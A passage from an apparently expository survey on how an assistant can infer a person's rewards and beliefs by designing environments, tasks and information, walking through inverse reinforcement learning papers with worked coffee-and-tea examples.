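The first stage finds the best and worst states. It groups the states into pairs, and in each state the person can either stay or move to the other state in the pair. Someone who stays in $s$, or moves there from $s'$, shows that $s$ is worth at least as much as $s'$. With $d$ states, one environment holds $d/2$ pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. About $\log_2 d$ experiments leave one candidate. Repeating the search but keeping the less preferred state from each pair finds the worst state.

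In the second stage, a person who enters the best or worst state stays there for good. In every other state $s$, they can stay put or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha_s$ and to the best with probability $1-\alpha_s$. On the rescaled measure, this gamble is worth $1-\alpha_s$. If the person takes it, $R(s)$ is at most $1-\alpha_s$, and if they stay, $R(s)$ is at least that. The next environment sets $1-\alpha_s$ to the midpoint of the remaining range for $R(s)$. Each state has its own $\alpha_s$, so one experiment halves the range for all of them.

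In an example with four states, each state is a different drink in Ana's cup. Tea is worth 1 to her, coffee 0.6, cocoa 0.3 and water 0, but the assistant doesn't know these values. It builds a machine with two buttons, one that keeps the current drink and one that changes it, and Ana knows exactly what each button does.

| Experiment | Effect of the "change" button | Ana's choices | What the assistant learns |
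|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swaps tea with coffee, and cocoa with water | Prefers tea; prefers cocoa | Coffee isn't best, cocoa isn't worst |
| 2 | Swaps tea with cocoa, and coffee with water | Prefers tea; prefers coffee | Tea is best, water is worst |
| 3 | Coffee or cocoa becomes tea with probability 0.5, otherwise water | Keeps coffee, gambles with cocoa | Coffee 0.5 to 1, cocoa 0 to 0.5 |
| 4 | Same, with probability 0.75 for coffee and 0.25 for cocoa | Gambles with coffee, keeps cocoa | Coffee 0.5 to 0.75, cocoa 0.25 to 0.5 |
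| 5 | Same, with 0.625 and 0.375 | Gambles with both | Coffee 0.5 to 0.625, cocoa 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 6 | Same, with 0.5625 and 0.3125 | Keeps coffee, gambles with cocoa | Coffee 0.56 to 0.63, cocoa 0.25 to 0.31 |

After six experiments, the midpoints of the two ranges are 0.59 and 0.28, and neither can be off by more than about 0.03. The second experiment compares the first round's winners and losers at the same time. Amin and Singh search for the best and worst states separately, which would take two more experiments here.

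The total number of experiments is of order $\log(d/\varepsilon)$. With a thousand states and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 27: ten to find the best state, ten to find the worst, and seven halvings. But each experiment reveals what the person would do in every state, which with a thousand states may mean a thousand choices. The total number of choices grows at least in proportion to the number of states.

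The method also works only if the person never makes mistakes and judges a gamble by its average value. If Ana dislikes risk, she will keep her cocoa even when the gamble is better on average, and the assistant will overestimate how much she likes cocoa. So when the experimenter doesn't know how a person makes choices, the person's goals remain ambiguous even if the experimenter can build any environment.

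### Choosing among the mazes available

Real experimenters can move walls and furniture, but they can't make a button that turns cocoa into tea half the time in every room of the house. For an observer limited to a fixed set of environments, Amin and Singh use a result that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000. A policy $\pi$ is optimal for a reward function $R$ exactly when, for every action $a$,

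$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

Here $R$ lists the reward of each state, $P_a$ and $P_\pi$ contain the transition probabilities under action $a$ and under the policy, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ gives the long-run value of each state to someone who follows the policy. The inequality therefore requires that, in each state, the expected value of the next state be at least as high under the person's action as under any other.

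Each experiment adds more of these inequalities, so the region of reward functions that satisfy all of them shrinks. For each available environment, the greedy algorithm finds the response that would remove the least volume from this region, then picks the environment where that minimum is largest. This avoids a weakness of the volume-removal score from robotics, which ranked a choice between two identical cups of tea highly. The greedy algorithm scores that choice zero because neither answer rules out any reward function.

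The greedy algorithm has a guarantee like those for greedy queries in general. If the best possible plan is guaranteed to remove a volume $V_n$ with $n$ environments, the greedy algorithm removes at least $V_n - \varepsilon$ after $n\ln(V_n/\varepsilon)$ environments.

Amin and Singh tested it on 10 by 10 grids with movable walls. In each simulation, one random square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. They measured error as the largest mistake on any square. To see how well a single maze could do, they generated 100 mazes and tried ten settings of a standard method on each, and the best result still had an error above 5.

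With 25 mazes chosen greedily, the error fell to 0.27. The better of two methods that picked mazes at random reached 0.97 after 25 mazes, a level the greedy method reached after 16. Guessing zero for a square worth 1 produces an error of 1, so an observer with an error of 0.97 may have missed the small rewards almost entirely.

The random methods also seemed to stop improving. Amin and Singh suggest that typical random mazes had already revealed all they could. The greedy method did better even though it chose from only ten sampled mazes each round. It used about a thousand sampled reward functions to estimate how much each maze would rule out.

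### When two environments are enough

A person who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more than one who always acts optimally, because how often they choose the worse of two options shows how close the options are in value. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) examines what this extra information can determine. It assumes that the person is a softmax planner, that the observer knows the planner's noise level and discount factor, and that the observer has watched long enough to know the policy exactly.

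In a single environment, this still leaves a large gap. Let $T(s'\mid s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to $s'$. For any policy $\pi$ that gives every action some probability, and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, the reward function

$$R(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

produces exactly that policy, with $v$ as the long-run value of each state. The observer can pick $v$ freely, so with $n$ states there are $n$ free numbers left over. The policy shows how much the person values each action overall, but leaves open how much of this comes from the immediate reward and how much from what the action leads to.

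Suppose Ana can pour coffee from a flask now, which is worth $x$ to her, or start a fresh pot, which is worth $y$ and will be ready one step later. Going without is worth 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 1$, the flask's advantage is $x - 0.9y$. If $x = 1$ and $y = 2$, this is $-0.8$, and she uses the flask 31% of the time. But she would use it just as often if $x = 0$ and $y = 0.89$.

Now the assistant replaces the pot with one that fails half the time, and tells Ana. The flask's advantage becomes $x - 0.45y = 0.1$, and she uses it 52% of the time. Subtracting one equation from the other gives $0.45y = 0.9$, so $y = 2$ and $x = 1$.

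Cao and colleagues prove the general version. Two environments with the same reward but different discount factors, or sufficiently different dynamics, determine the reward function up to an added constant. The scale is no longer free, as it was for Amin and Singh, because the known noise level provides a unit. "Sufficiently different" has an exact meaning. With $\tilde\gamma$ and $\tilde T$ for the second environment, the condition is that whenever two functions $w$ and $\tilde w$ satisfy

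$$w(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde T(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s')$$

for every state and action, at least one of them is constant. Each side is a change to the reward that would leave behaviour the same in its own environment. The condition ensures that no such change, other than adding a constant, goes unnoticed in both.

An assistant can't easily change how patient Ana is, so in practice it would have to vary the dynamics. The theorem also assumes perfect knowledge of both policies, and Cao and colleagues warn that estimation errors can grow large if the equations are nearly redundant. Two environments can be enough, but the size of the error depends heavily on which two are used. In the coffee example, where the true value of $y$ is 2, 100 choices with each pot would give a standard error of about 0.65. If the second pot worked 99% of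 the time instead of half the time, the standard error would be about 34.

### Looking for the environment where a guess would cost most

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the next environment by asking where the observer's current uncertainty would do most damage. For a given policy, they average, over all candidate reward functions, the value it would lose compared with the best policy for each candidate. This average is the Bayesian regret. For every environment they find the policy with the lowest regret, then show the person the environment where even that policy does worst:

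$$\max_{T}\;\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_{R,T} - V^{\pi}_{R,T}\big].$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{R,T}$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under reward $R$ and dynamics $T$, and $V^*_{R,T}$ is the highest value possible.

For instance, an assistant may think Ana equally likely to want tea or coffee, with the right drink worth 1 and the wrong one 0. In a kitchen where both fit on one tray, it can bring both, so the regret is 0. If taking one puts the other out of reach, any policy is wrong half the time, so the regret is 0.5. If neither is within reach, the regret is 0 because no policy could do better. The rule therefore picks the kitchen that forces a choice over the one where neither drink is within reach. It also ignores uncertainty about places that no sensible policy would visit. If the regret reaches zero in every environment, optimizing the average of the remaining reward functions gives an optimal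 policy in each environment.

Regret measures how much uncertainty about the reward function matters in an environment, which isn't quite the same as how much a demonstration there would reduce that uncertainty. When one is high, the other usually is too, because reward functions with different optimal policies also lead to different demonstrations.

Kleine Buening and colleagues illustrate the method with a maze that has three goal squares and patches of lava. The learner can add or move obstacles, and it sees two demonstrations in each maze. If the maze stays the same, the demonstrator keeps going to the nearest goal and the learner doesn't find the others. After three mazes chosen by regret, the learner located all three goals and most of the lava. Three random mazes didn't reveal every goal, and some random mazes were impossible to solve.

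They then tested a second version on simulated physics tasks. It avoids calculating probabilities over reward functions by treating the separate estimates from each environment as the candidates. For each task, they built 20 environments for demonstrations and 10 for testing by adding walls, changing gravity or altering the simulated body. Every method received 50 demonstrations. In the scores below, which come from the test environments, 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the expert's level.

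| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment | Copying the expert's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

Learning from several environments beat learning from one in nearly every case. Choosing the environments carefully clearly helped in the maze and probably helped in Swimmer, but there was no reliable difference between chosen and random environments in Hopper and HalfCheetah. In Swimmer, copying the expert worked best because the same movements worked under every change of gravity and body. A learned reward function is useful only if the new environment requires different behaviour.

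### Designing the scene and the comparison together

Demonstrations require a person to perform the task in each new environment. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses an easier task, in which the person chooses between two robot paths through an environment that the program generates. It models the value of a path as a weighted sum of features, such as its length or how often it passes over a laptop, and keeps a probability distribution over the weights.

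The program searches on two levels. For a given environment, it samples many possible sets of weights from the distribution, keeps a few that differ widely, and plans the best path for each. It then compares all pairs of these paths and keeps the pair with the highest information gain. An outer search changes the environment, for example by rearranging the objects on a table or replacing a road's asphalt with grass, and looks for the environment whose best pair has the highest information gain.

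The outer search matters because the environment limits which preferences a person's choices can reveal. If the shortest road is paved all the way, a person who hates asphalt and a person who doesn't care will choose the same route. If one stretch of that road is changed to asphalt and there is a longer paved detour, they will choose different routes.

In simulations with ten artificial users per task, Tung and colleagues measured the correlation between the learned and true rewards. The final correlation was 0.998 for landing a spacecraft in wind, 0.979 for carrying coffee across a cluttered table and 0.906 for delivering food through a street network. A baseline that kept the environment fixed and planned from the average of its current beliefs levelled off at around 0.6. Removing either half of the method lowered the final accuracy or slowed the learning.

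Random environments did worse than designed ones, except that in the delivery task, random paths through random environments were competitive. This was partly because those paths didn't have to reach the destination and so covered a wider range of features. Such paths are hard for a real person to judge.

Tung and colleagues then ran a study with 25 people, who answered six questions per task with each of three methods. They assigned the participants' goals, which were to keep the cup away from electronics and to avoid crossing asphalt roads.

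| Median result | CRED | Random paths and environments | Average belief, fixed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the true reward, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with the true reward, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

The medians for CRED and random paths differed on the table task, but the difference was not statistically significant. To define the "true reward", the researchers translated their instructions into exact weights, such as a penalty of 5 for asphalt and 2 for grass. The instructions, as described, asked for behaviour and gave no such ratio, so part of the remaining error may come from participants who understood the task but weighed grass differently.

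### Selecting dynamics with a guarantee

Neither the regret rule nor CRED has a bound on how many demonstrations or answers it needs. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the number of demonstrations. The learner has a fixed list of dynamics and picks one per round. The demonstrator follows a softmax policy with a known noise level, and the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The learned reward should work across the whole list, so failure is measured by the largest loss that a policy following it has in any environment on the list.

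Under a given set of dynamics, only some changes to the weights alter the demonstrator's behaviour. The directions of these changes form what Villin and colleagues call the identifiable subspace. The subspace excludes changes to rewards in places that the person can't reach, and changes that only shift reward between the present and the future, like those that $v$ allows in Cao and colleagues' formula. No number of demonstrations under the same dynamics can reveal these excluded changes, but a different set of dynamics has its own identifiable subspace, which may include them.

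Within the subspace, some directions are easier to learn than others. For each set of dynamics $P$, a matrix $H_P$ records how strongly behaviour responds to a small change in each direction, and hence how much one round of demonstrations reveals about it. Adding up these matrices over the first $k$ rounds gives $H_k$, the information collected so far. The learner scores each candidate by

$$g_k(P) = \big\lVert H_k^{-1/2}\,H_P\,H_k^{-1/2}\big\rVert,$$

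which is the largest amount that $P$ would add in any direction relative to what the learner already has there. It then requests a demonstration under the dynamics with the highest score.

Suppose one kitchen layout shows only how Ana compares tea with coffee, and another shows only how much she minds walking. After nine demonstrations in the first and one in the second, the layouts score 1/9 and 1. The learner picks the second because another demonstration there would double its information about how much she minds walking.

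These scores depend on the unknown reward, so the learner has to calculate them from its current estimate, which is unreliable at first. The learner therefore starts with a warm-up, going through the list in turn, and uses the scores to choose once the estimate is close enough.

Villin and colleagues prove that the largest loss across the dynamics on the list then falls in proportion to $1/n$, up to logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the number of rounds. The error in the weights shrinks more slowly, roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, but the loss depends on the square of that error because a slightly wrong reward function still leads to a nearly optimal policy. The number of dynamics on the list affects only the length of the warm-up, not the rate. If dynamics outside the list make the person's behaviour depend on directions that nothing on the list identifies, they add a loss that no amount of data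 from the list can remove.

The first experiments used sets of ten randomly generated environments. Choosing among them gave no advantage when all ten revealed the same things, and helped most when some were similar and others differed. After 100 demonstrations from a mixed set like this, Villin and colleagues measured the largest loss over 1,000 new environments. It was 0.136 for their two-phase method, 0.165 for the regret rule of Kleine Buening and colleagues, 0.196 for using each environment in turn, and 0.244 for staying in one environment. Skipping the warm-up reduced the loss further, to 0.126.

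The approach reduced the number of demonstrations most on a set of 100 random mazes. Without a warm-up, the learner reached the same loss after 20 demonstrations as it would after 100 by going through the mazes in turn. The claim that the approach needs up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from this result, but the $1/n$ guarantee covers only the version with a warm-up, which caught up after about 60. The researchers used a third of the demonstrations in these tests for the warm-up because the length that the theory requires depends on the unknown reward, so they could not calculate it. They suggest that it is longer than necessary.

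The learner often picked mazes in which the demonstrator couldn't reach any goal. These mazes are informative under the softmax rule, although Kleine Buening and colleagues had described unsolvable mazes as useless. A demonstrator who wanders evenly around an open area with no reachable goal shows that all the squares there are worth the same. This inference depends heavily on the model of the demonstrator, and in these experiments the demonstrator was a program that followed the softmax rule exactly. A real person who finds every goal walled off might stop trying or ask someone to remove the walls, and the learner would misinterpret either response.

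### When the person misunderstands the new environment

All the methods that learn from demonstrations assume that the person knows how each new environment works. Suppose instead that the assistant swaps in the coffee pot that fails half the time, and Ana doesn't notice. She keeps choosing as if the pot always worked, so she uses the flask 31% of the time with either pot. The assistant, which believes she knows about the change, has to solve

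$$x - 0.9y = -0.8, \qquad x - 0.45y = -0.8.$$

The only solution is $y = 0$ and $x = -0.8$. The assistant concludes that fresh coffee has no value to Ana and that she would rather go without coffee than drink from the flask. In fact she likes both, and likes fresh coffee twice as much. If she had partly noticed and thought that the pot worked 75% of the time, the assistant would get $y = 1$ and $x = 0.1$, which is less absurd and so harder to recognize as a mistake.

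Cao and colleagues assume correct beliefs, but their formula shows what happens in general when the person lacks them. Let $\tilde T$ now be the dynamics that the person believes in and $T$ the true ones. If the assistant gets the long-run values $v$ right and assumes that the person knows $T$, it infers the reward

$$\hat R(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}\big[\tilde T(s'\mid s,a) - T(s'\mid s,a)\big]\,v(s').$$

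The second term is the person's mistake, measured in reward. If they expect an action to turn out better than it does, they seem to enjoy the action for its own sake. In the coffee example, Ana overestimates the unreliable pot's chance of working by 0.5, so starting it appears to bring her an extra reward of $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 2 = 0.9$.

More data doesn't necessarily expose the error. If Ana never learns how reliable any pot is, her choices stay the same whatever the assistant installs. Someone who doesn't care about fresh coffee would make the same choices, so the wrong reward function fits every experiment perfectly. Similarly, if a person in the maze doesn't know about a new shortcut to x and settles for y, the observer will infer a stronger preference for y. A customer who goes to the farther donut shop may also just not have heard of the nearer one.

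The selection rules can make this worse. They favour environments that differ from the earlier ones, because those reveal new directions of the reward, but a person is also more likely to misjudge an unfamiliar environment. Comparisons like CRED's reduce the risk, since the person sees the whole path and doesn't have to predict where each action leads. The person can still be wrong about consequences the picture leaves out, such as how much energy a robot uses on grass, which is why Tung and colleagues told their participants about it. With demonstrations, the assistant can let Ana practise with the new pot before treating her choices as evidence, or first give her a task with a known goal to learn how reliable she thinks the pot is.

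## Setting known tasks to reveal beliefs

The assistant misjudged the case of the unreliable coffee pot because it knew neither how much Ana valued fresh coffee nor how reliable she thought the pot was. The assistant can remove the first unknown by giving her a task with set rewards. Suppose it asks her to serve a guest and offers 1 point for pouring from the flask or 2 points for serving a fresh cup, which takes one step longer. If she values the points as intended and believes that the pot works with probability $p$, the flask's advantage is $1 - 0.9 \times 2p$. She uses the flask 31% of the time, which corresponds to an advantage of −0.8, so $p = 1$, meaning she thinks the pot never fails.

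The assistant can now reinterpret the choices Ana makes for herself. Because she hadn't noticed a difference between the two pots, both pots give the same equation, $x - 0.9y = -0.8$. The assistant therefore can't determine her values until it makes a change she can see, such as a slower pot. It knows less about her values than it thought it did, but it has corrected its earlier error.

### Learning how someone thinks a machine works

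Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turned this idea into an algorithm. They assume that a person follows the softmax rule but calculates the value of each action from their own beliefs about the dynamics, $\tilde T$. For a task $i$ with known reward $R_i$, those values satisfy

$$Q_i(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \tilde T(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big],$$

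where $V_i(s')$ is the long-run value of the next state. Each task has its own values, but all tasks share one $\tilde T$. The algorithm looks for the $\tilde T$ that makes the person's actions most probable across all the tasks.

One task is rarely enough to reveal what a person believes. If the person always heads for the same target, their actions are consistent with believing that every button leads straight there. That explanation fails once the target moves and the person presses different buttons. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks, and sometimes also assume that the person expects only outcomes that some action could really produce.

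The researchers first tested the method on a simulated user in a 7 by 7 grid who had mixed up the four direction keys. The estimates of the user's beliefs improved as the number of tasks grew, and they were much better when the user made the same mix-up everywhere than when it varied from place to place. The researchers then hid the rewards. A standard IRL method, which assumed that the user knew what the keys did, failed to learn the rewards from the user's misguided attempts, but it succeeded when it used the beliefs learned from the known tasks. A third method, which estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time, beat random behaviour but did much worse than learning the beliefs first.

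Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in nine places, which gave nine tasks, and each player tried each task five times without assistance. They crashed often, and the program found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game, where forces are weaker.

It used this result to help the players. For each key press, it predicted where the player expected the craft to go, then fired the thrusters that would take the craft there under the real physics. With this help, players succeeded at landing significantly more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a 7-point scale.

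The help worked, but that doesn't prove the players held a false belief. Someone who knows the physics perfectly but reacts too slowly would also play as if the game ran at a lower speed. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people might similarly know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler model because the full calculation is too hard. Correcting the thrusters helps whether or not players are wrong about the speed, but telling them the true speed helps only if they are.

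### Finding where an agent switches

The Lunar Lander program chose among a limited set of possible physics. Later theoretical work is about when a person's or program's behaviour in known tasks is enough to determine its whole model of its environment. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) explains the main technique using an agent that chooses between two treatments. A hidden variable, either 0 or 1, determines which treatment works. The experimenter sets it to 1 with probability $\alpha$, tells the agent the value of $\alpha$, and varies $\alpha$ until the agent switches treatments.

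Suppose treatment A works only when the variable is 1, and then cures a share $a$ of patients, while B works only when it is 0, and then cures a share $b$. An agent that wants to cure as many patients as possible is indifferent when

$$\alpha a = (1-\alpha)\, b.$$

If the agent switches at $\alpha = 0.4$, it must believe that $a = 1.5b$. If we know that it puts $b$ at 0.6, we can infer that it puts $a$ at 0.9. Watching the same agent in one hospital where $\alpha$ is always 0.7 would show only that it prefers A there, and many other values of $a$ and $b$ would also explain that preference.

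*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) generalised this technique. As Levine presents the paper's theorem, the experimenter makes many local changes to the environment, such as fixing a variable, flipping it, or hiding an observation from the agent. If the agent responds optimally to every change, the experimenter can infer from its choices which variables influence its utility, how they influence one another, and with what probabilities. If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible utility, the error in the inferred model grows in proportion to the shortfall.

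The agent has to keep succeeding as the environment changes. Levine's counterexample is a thermostat that someone has connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner and makes the room colder. It kept the room at the right temperature before the change, but its behaviour never depended on what the connected device did.

The theorem assumes a known utility function and unlimited, exact access to the agent's policy. It covers only decisions that don't alter the variables the utility depends on. Levine lists the case with a limited number of noisy observations as an open problem, so nobody can yet use the theorem to say how many treatment choices a real doctor would have to make.

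### Choosing between two long goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. For an environment with finitely many states, which the agent can see and move between, they recover the probability that an action in one state leads to another state.

In their query, applied to Ana's coffee pot, Ana presses a blue or a red button and then starts the pot ten times. Pressing blue wins her a prize if the pot works at most $k$ times, and pressing red wins her the prize if it works more than $k$ times. Her choice of button therefore shows which result she thinks is more likely, much as a bet would. The assistant repeats the query with different values of $k$.

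If Ana believes that the pot works 70% of the time and that each attempt is independent, she sees these chances:

| $k$ | Chance of winning with blue (at most $k$) | Chance of winning with red (more than $k$) | Ana presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | red |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | red |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | blue |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | blue |

She switches at 7, the median number of successes she expects, so the assistant estimates her belief at 7/10. If she chooses perfectly, any belief between about 0.64 and 0.74 would make her switch at 7. The assistant can find the switching point with at most four queries by trying middle values of $k$ first.

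The ten attempts give the assistant a scale for measuring probabilities. The choices of a *myopic* agent, which cares only about what happens immediately after its first action, can show which action is better but not how likely it is to succeed. Suppose Ana can start one of two pots, once, and only wants it to work. If both are equally reliable, either choice is optimal, whether the pots work 1% or 99% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that even the complete policy of an optimal myopic agent puts no limit on any single transition probability.

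Their main theorem allows for agents that make mistakes. Let $\delta$ be the largest shortfall, so that on every goal the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. If $P$ is the true probability and $\hat P$ the estimate from $N$ attempts, then

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{N(1-\delta)}}.$$

Richens and colleagues state the bound in terms of goal depth, the number of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in sequence. Here the depth is $2N+1$, because the button counts as one sub-goal and each of the $N$ attempts adds two. The first is reaching the pot and starting it, and the second is getting the required result.

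For $P = 0.7$ and ten attempts, the largest possible error is 0.14 for a perfect agent and 0.20 for one with $\delta = 0.5$. The less reliable agent might switch anywhere from 6 to 8. Reducing the maximum error to 0.05 would take 84 attempts with the perfect agent and 168 with the other. Any $\delta$ below 1 is good enough if the goals are long enough, because an agent can't maintain even a modest success rate on very long goals without a fairly accurate model. This is little help with people, since few could reliably compare plans with 168 attempts. When $\delta$ is small, the error falls faster, roughly in proportion to $1/N$.

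As stated, the theorem recovers the real dynamics because it measures success in the real environment. But Ana may choose well given her beliefs and still be wrong about the pot. Richens and colleagues cover this case by measuring the agent's success under its own model instead. The same procedure then recovers the agent's beliefs, with the same bound. The agent can be wrong about the world, but it still has to choose nearly as well as its beliefs allow.

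They tested a simpler version of the procedure on programs in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each program had learned a model of the environment from between 500 and 10,000 random steps, and used it to plan. The procedure used only the programs' choices. For the best-trained programs, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 with a maximum depth of 10 to 0.032 with a depth of 100, then stayed almost the same up to a depth of 600. For the least-trained programs, the error levelled off at about 0.155.

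These errors are measured against the true environment, so the part that remained even with longer goals probably comes from the programs' own mistaken models. An assistant trying to learn beliefs should recover those mistakes. Every program failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing useful, but the average error stayed low. However, the programs planned optimally with explicit models, which makes their beliefs much easier to infer than people's.

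### Predicting what happens somewhere new

An observer who learns an agent's beliefs from known settings can't necessarily predict what it will do elsewhere. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much uncertainty remains. They assume that the agent chooses the best action according to its own model, that the observer can see the utility the agent pursues, and that the model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in the known setting, which they call grounding.

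One example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. In the known setting, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. Treatment 1 heals all of these patients and treatment 0 heals half. The task is to predict which treatment the AI will choose for people who take a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure.

For the 40% who would have had good blood pressure anyway, the drug changes nothing. Nobody has observed how the other 60% respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is good, so the AI might believe anything about them. The share of all patients that it expects each treatment to heal therefore has these limits:

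| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 |
| Treatment 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 |

The AI's preference for treatment 1 over treatment 0 lies between $0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4$ and $1.0 - 0.2 = 0.8$. Because this range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues prove that the limits are tight: for each end of the range, some model gives that value and fits everything the observer has seen. If the AI's beliefs about the known setting may be off by up to 0.1 in total variation distance (a standard measure of how far two distributions differ), the range widens to between −0.55 and 0.88.

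More observation of the same patients wouldn't narrow the range, but interventions can. The simplest would be to give the second drug to some patients and let the AI learn from the results. A partial intervention also helps if it makes the known setting more like the new one. Suppose the new setting fixes both blood pressure and diet, and the AI has already learned from a trial that fixed diet alone. In that trial, 80% of patients had good blood pressure, and treatment 1 again healed all of these patients while treatment 0 healed half. In the new setting, the AI must expect treatment 1 to heal at least 80% of patients and treatment 0 at most $40\% + 20\% = 60\%$, so the observer can rule out treatment 0.

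The observer also has to know what the AI thinks has changed. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure is different, but not what, its earlier behaviour doesn't rule out any decision. The range then runs from −1 to 1, as if the observer had never watched the AI.

These limits are consistent with Richens and Everitt's theorem. The theorem covers an agent that has already shown that it does well under every change on a long list, so its choices reveal a full causal model. Bellot and colleagues ask what an observer can predict without most of that evidence. An assistant that has seen Ana carry out tasks only in her own kitchen is closer to the situation Bellot and colleagues study. It may know exactly what she expects of her coffee pot and still have little idea what she would expect of it after a power cut.

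### When the person has a goal of their own

Every method here takes the goal as given, either because the experimenter assigned it or because the observer can see the utility. But the agent might be pursuing a private goal, in which case, Levine notes, behaviour alone can't reveal both the goal and the model without further assumptions.

In their medical example, Bellot and colleagues suppose that the AI pursues its own idea of health, and that the observer knows only that when the official measure is good, the AI's measure is also good at least 90% of the time. They calculate that the limits on the AI's preference for treatment 1 then widen to −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer assumes no connection between the two measures, the limits are −1 and 1, and earlier behaviour again predicts nothing.

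Ana keeps coffee in the left kitchen drawer and tea in the right. The assistant asks her to fetch tea for a guest, and she opens the left drawer. If the assistant assumes she is trying to fetch tea, it will conclude she thinks the tea is on the left. But she may know where everything is and want coffee for herself. Both explanations fit her choice equally well, so the assistant can't resolve the original ambiguity by setting a task that she ignores.

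A control task can expose the private goal by keeping the instruction but removing any chance of a mistake. The assistant asks Ana to fetch tea in a strange kitchen with glass-fronted drawers. If she takes coffee there, the problem was never where she thought the tea was. A second control, asking for coffee in her own kitchen, separates the explanations further:

| Why Ana went left when asked for tea | Asked for tea, glass-fronted drawers | Asked for coffee, her own kitchen |
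|---|---|---|
| Believes the tea is on the left | takes tea | goes right |
| Knows where it is, wants coffee | takes coffee | goes left |
| Knows where it is, does the opposite of what she is told | takes coffee | goes right |
| Knows where it is, reaches left out of habit | takes tea | goes left |

Each row has a different pair of responses, if we ignore slips. But glass fronts also let other people see what Ana takes. If she wants coffee but doesn't want to be caught ignoring the request, she will take tea from a glass-fronted drawer and still go left at home, so on these two tasks she would look like someone with a habit. The assistant could instead let her look inside the opaque drawers, then let her fetch the drink unobserved and check afterwards which drink is missing.

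A private goal can also distort a measured belief without reversing it. Suppose Ana is fond of her coffee pot, and backing it to succeed is worth an extra 35% of the prize to her. At $k = 7$, pressing red is now worth $0.38 + 0.35 = 0.73$ to her, compared with 0.62 for blue. She doesn't switch until $k = 8$, so the assistant records a belief of 0.8 instead of 0.7. To check for this, it can repeat the query with a similar pot that has a displayed record of 700 successes in 1,000 starts. If she accepts that record as a guide and still switches at 8, her fondness for the pots is affecting her answers.

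The Lunar Lander study is open to the same doubt. Its reward function penalised speed and tilt as well as crashes, and the players may have cared less about speed and tilt than these penalties implied. A player who enjoys coming down fast can look much like one who underestimates gravity. Drawing the craft's predicted path on the screen would separate them, because someone who still came down fast could no longer be misjudging the physics. Reddy and colleagues compared only assisted and unassisted play, but the players' ratings are some evidence that they didn't prefer speed. With assistance, the craft flew 30% slower on average, and players' agreement that they enjoyed the game rose from 3.9 to 5.9 out of 7.

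## Changing what the person knows

Ana may ignore a task the assistant sets her and look for the drink she wants, so the assistant can instead leave her goal alone and change what she knows. It watches her choose, tells her a fact relevant to the choice, and watches her choose again. For example, she opens the left drawer, and the assistant tells her the tea is in the right one. She should switch to the right drawer if she was looking for tea, but open the left one again if she wanted coffee.

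Public health campaigns also depend on the distinction between what people believe and what they want. Mononen notes in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* that information can help drivers who don't wear seat belts because they think only reckless people crash, but drivers who find seat belts uncomfortable need better belts.

### Observe, inform, observe again

In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2020) ran this test on participants acting as employers. The employers read profiles of 20 workers who had answered a series of questions, and stated the highest wage they would pay each one. The profiles gave nationality, gender, age and details such as favourite films, but nothing about performance. Employers earned more if the worker they hired had answered more questions correctly.

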